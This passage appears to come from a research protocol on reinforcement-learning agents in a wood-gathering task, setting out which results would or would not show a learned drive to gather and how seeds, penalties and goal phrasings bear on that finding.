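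The clearest evidence for a drive would be a group of agents with p = 0.9 or 0.98 that gather less wood as the penalty for gathering rises, have the same λ for both rewards, and do not try to pick up wood when their pack is full. Their training included goals that need no wood, so they could have learned that such goals exist.

### Results that would leave the question open

Suppose that agents gather needlessly only at a p of 1. These agents have never had a goal that needs no wood or seen the words "nothing" or "any load". They may have a drive to gather, or they may have learned to ignore the description until they have some wood. Adding a few goals that need no wood would teach them the words, but it would also teach them when not to gather. Every version of this arm has that trade-off, so its results can only support a finding from the other arms.

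An agent that gathers equally often at all five penalties may have a reflex or a λ far above 0.16. The goal "Reach the tree carrying nothing" helps tell these apart, because gathering then loses the whole reward. If the agent leaves the wood alone, the experimenter can add penalties between 0.16 and 1 to find where it stops gathering. If it still takes the wood, a reflex is more likely, although a drive that outweighs the goal would produce the same behavior until the full-pack test.

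If the half-way price doubles when the reward doubles, the protocol cannot distinguish insurance from a drive that grows with the payoff. Reporting such agents as a separate group would be more useful than counting them as evidence for either explanation.

The results would also be hard to interpret if agents trained at a p of 0.5 gathered needlessly as often as those trained at 0.98. Half of the training goals at 0.5 punish gathering, so the cause might be something the arms share, such as a layout that makes trees hard to ignore.

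Finally, the experimenter might find only the planted drive. With 60 seeds per arm, that would mean the share of seeds that produce a detectable drive is probably below 5% in each arm. But a λ of 0.01 would be too small to distinguish from error, and a larger network or a different training algorithm might still produce drives that these agents did not develop.
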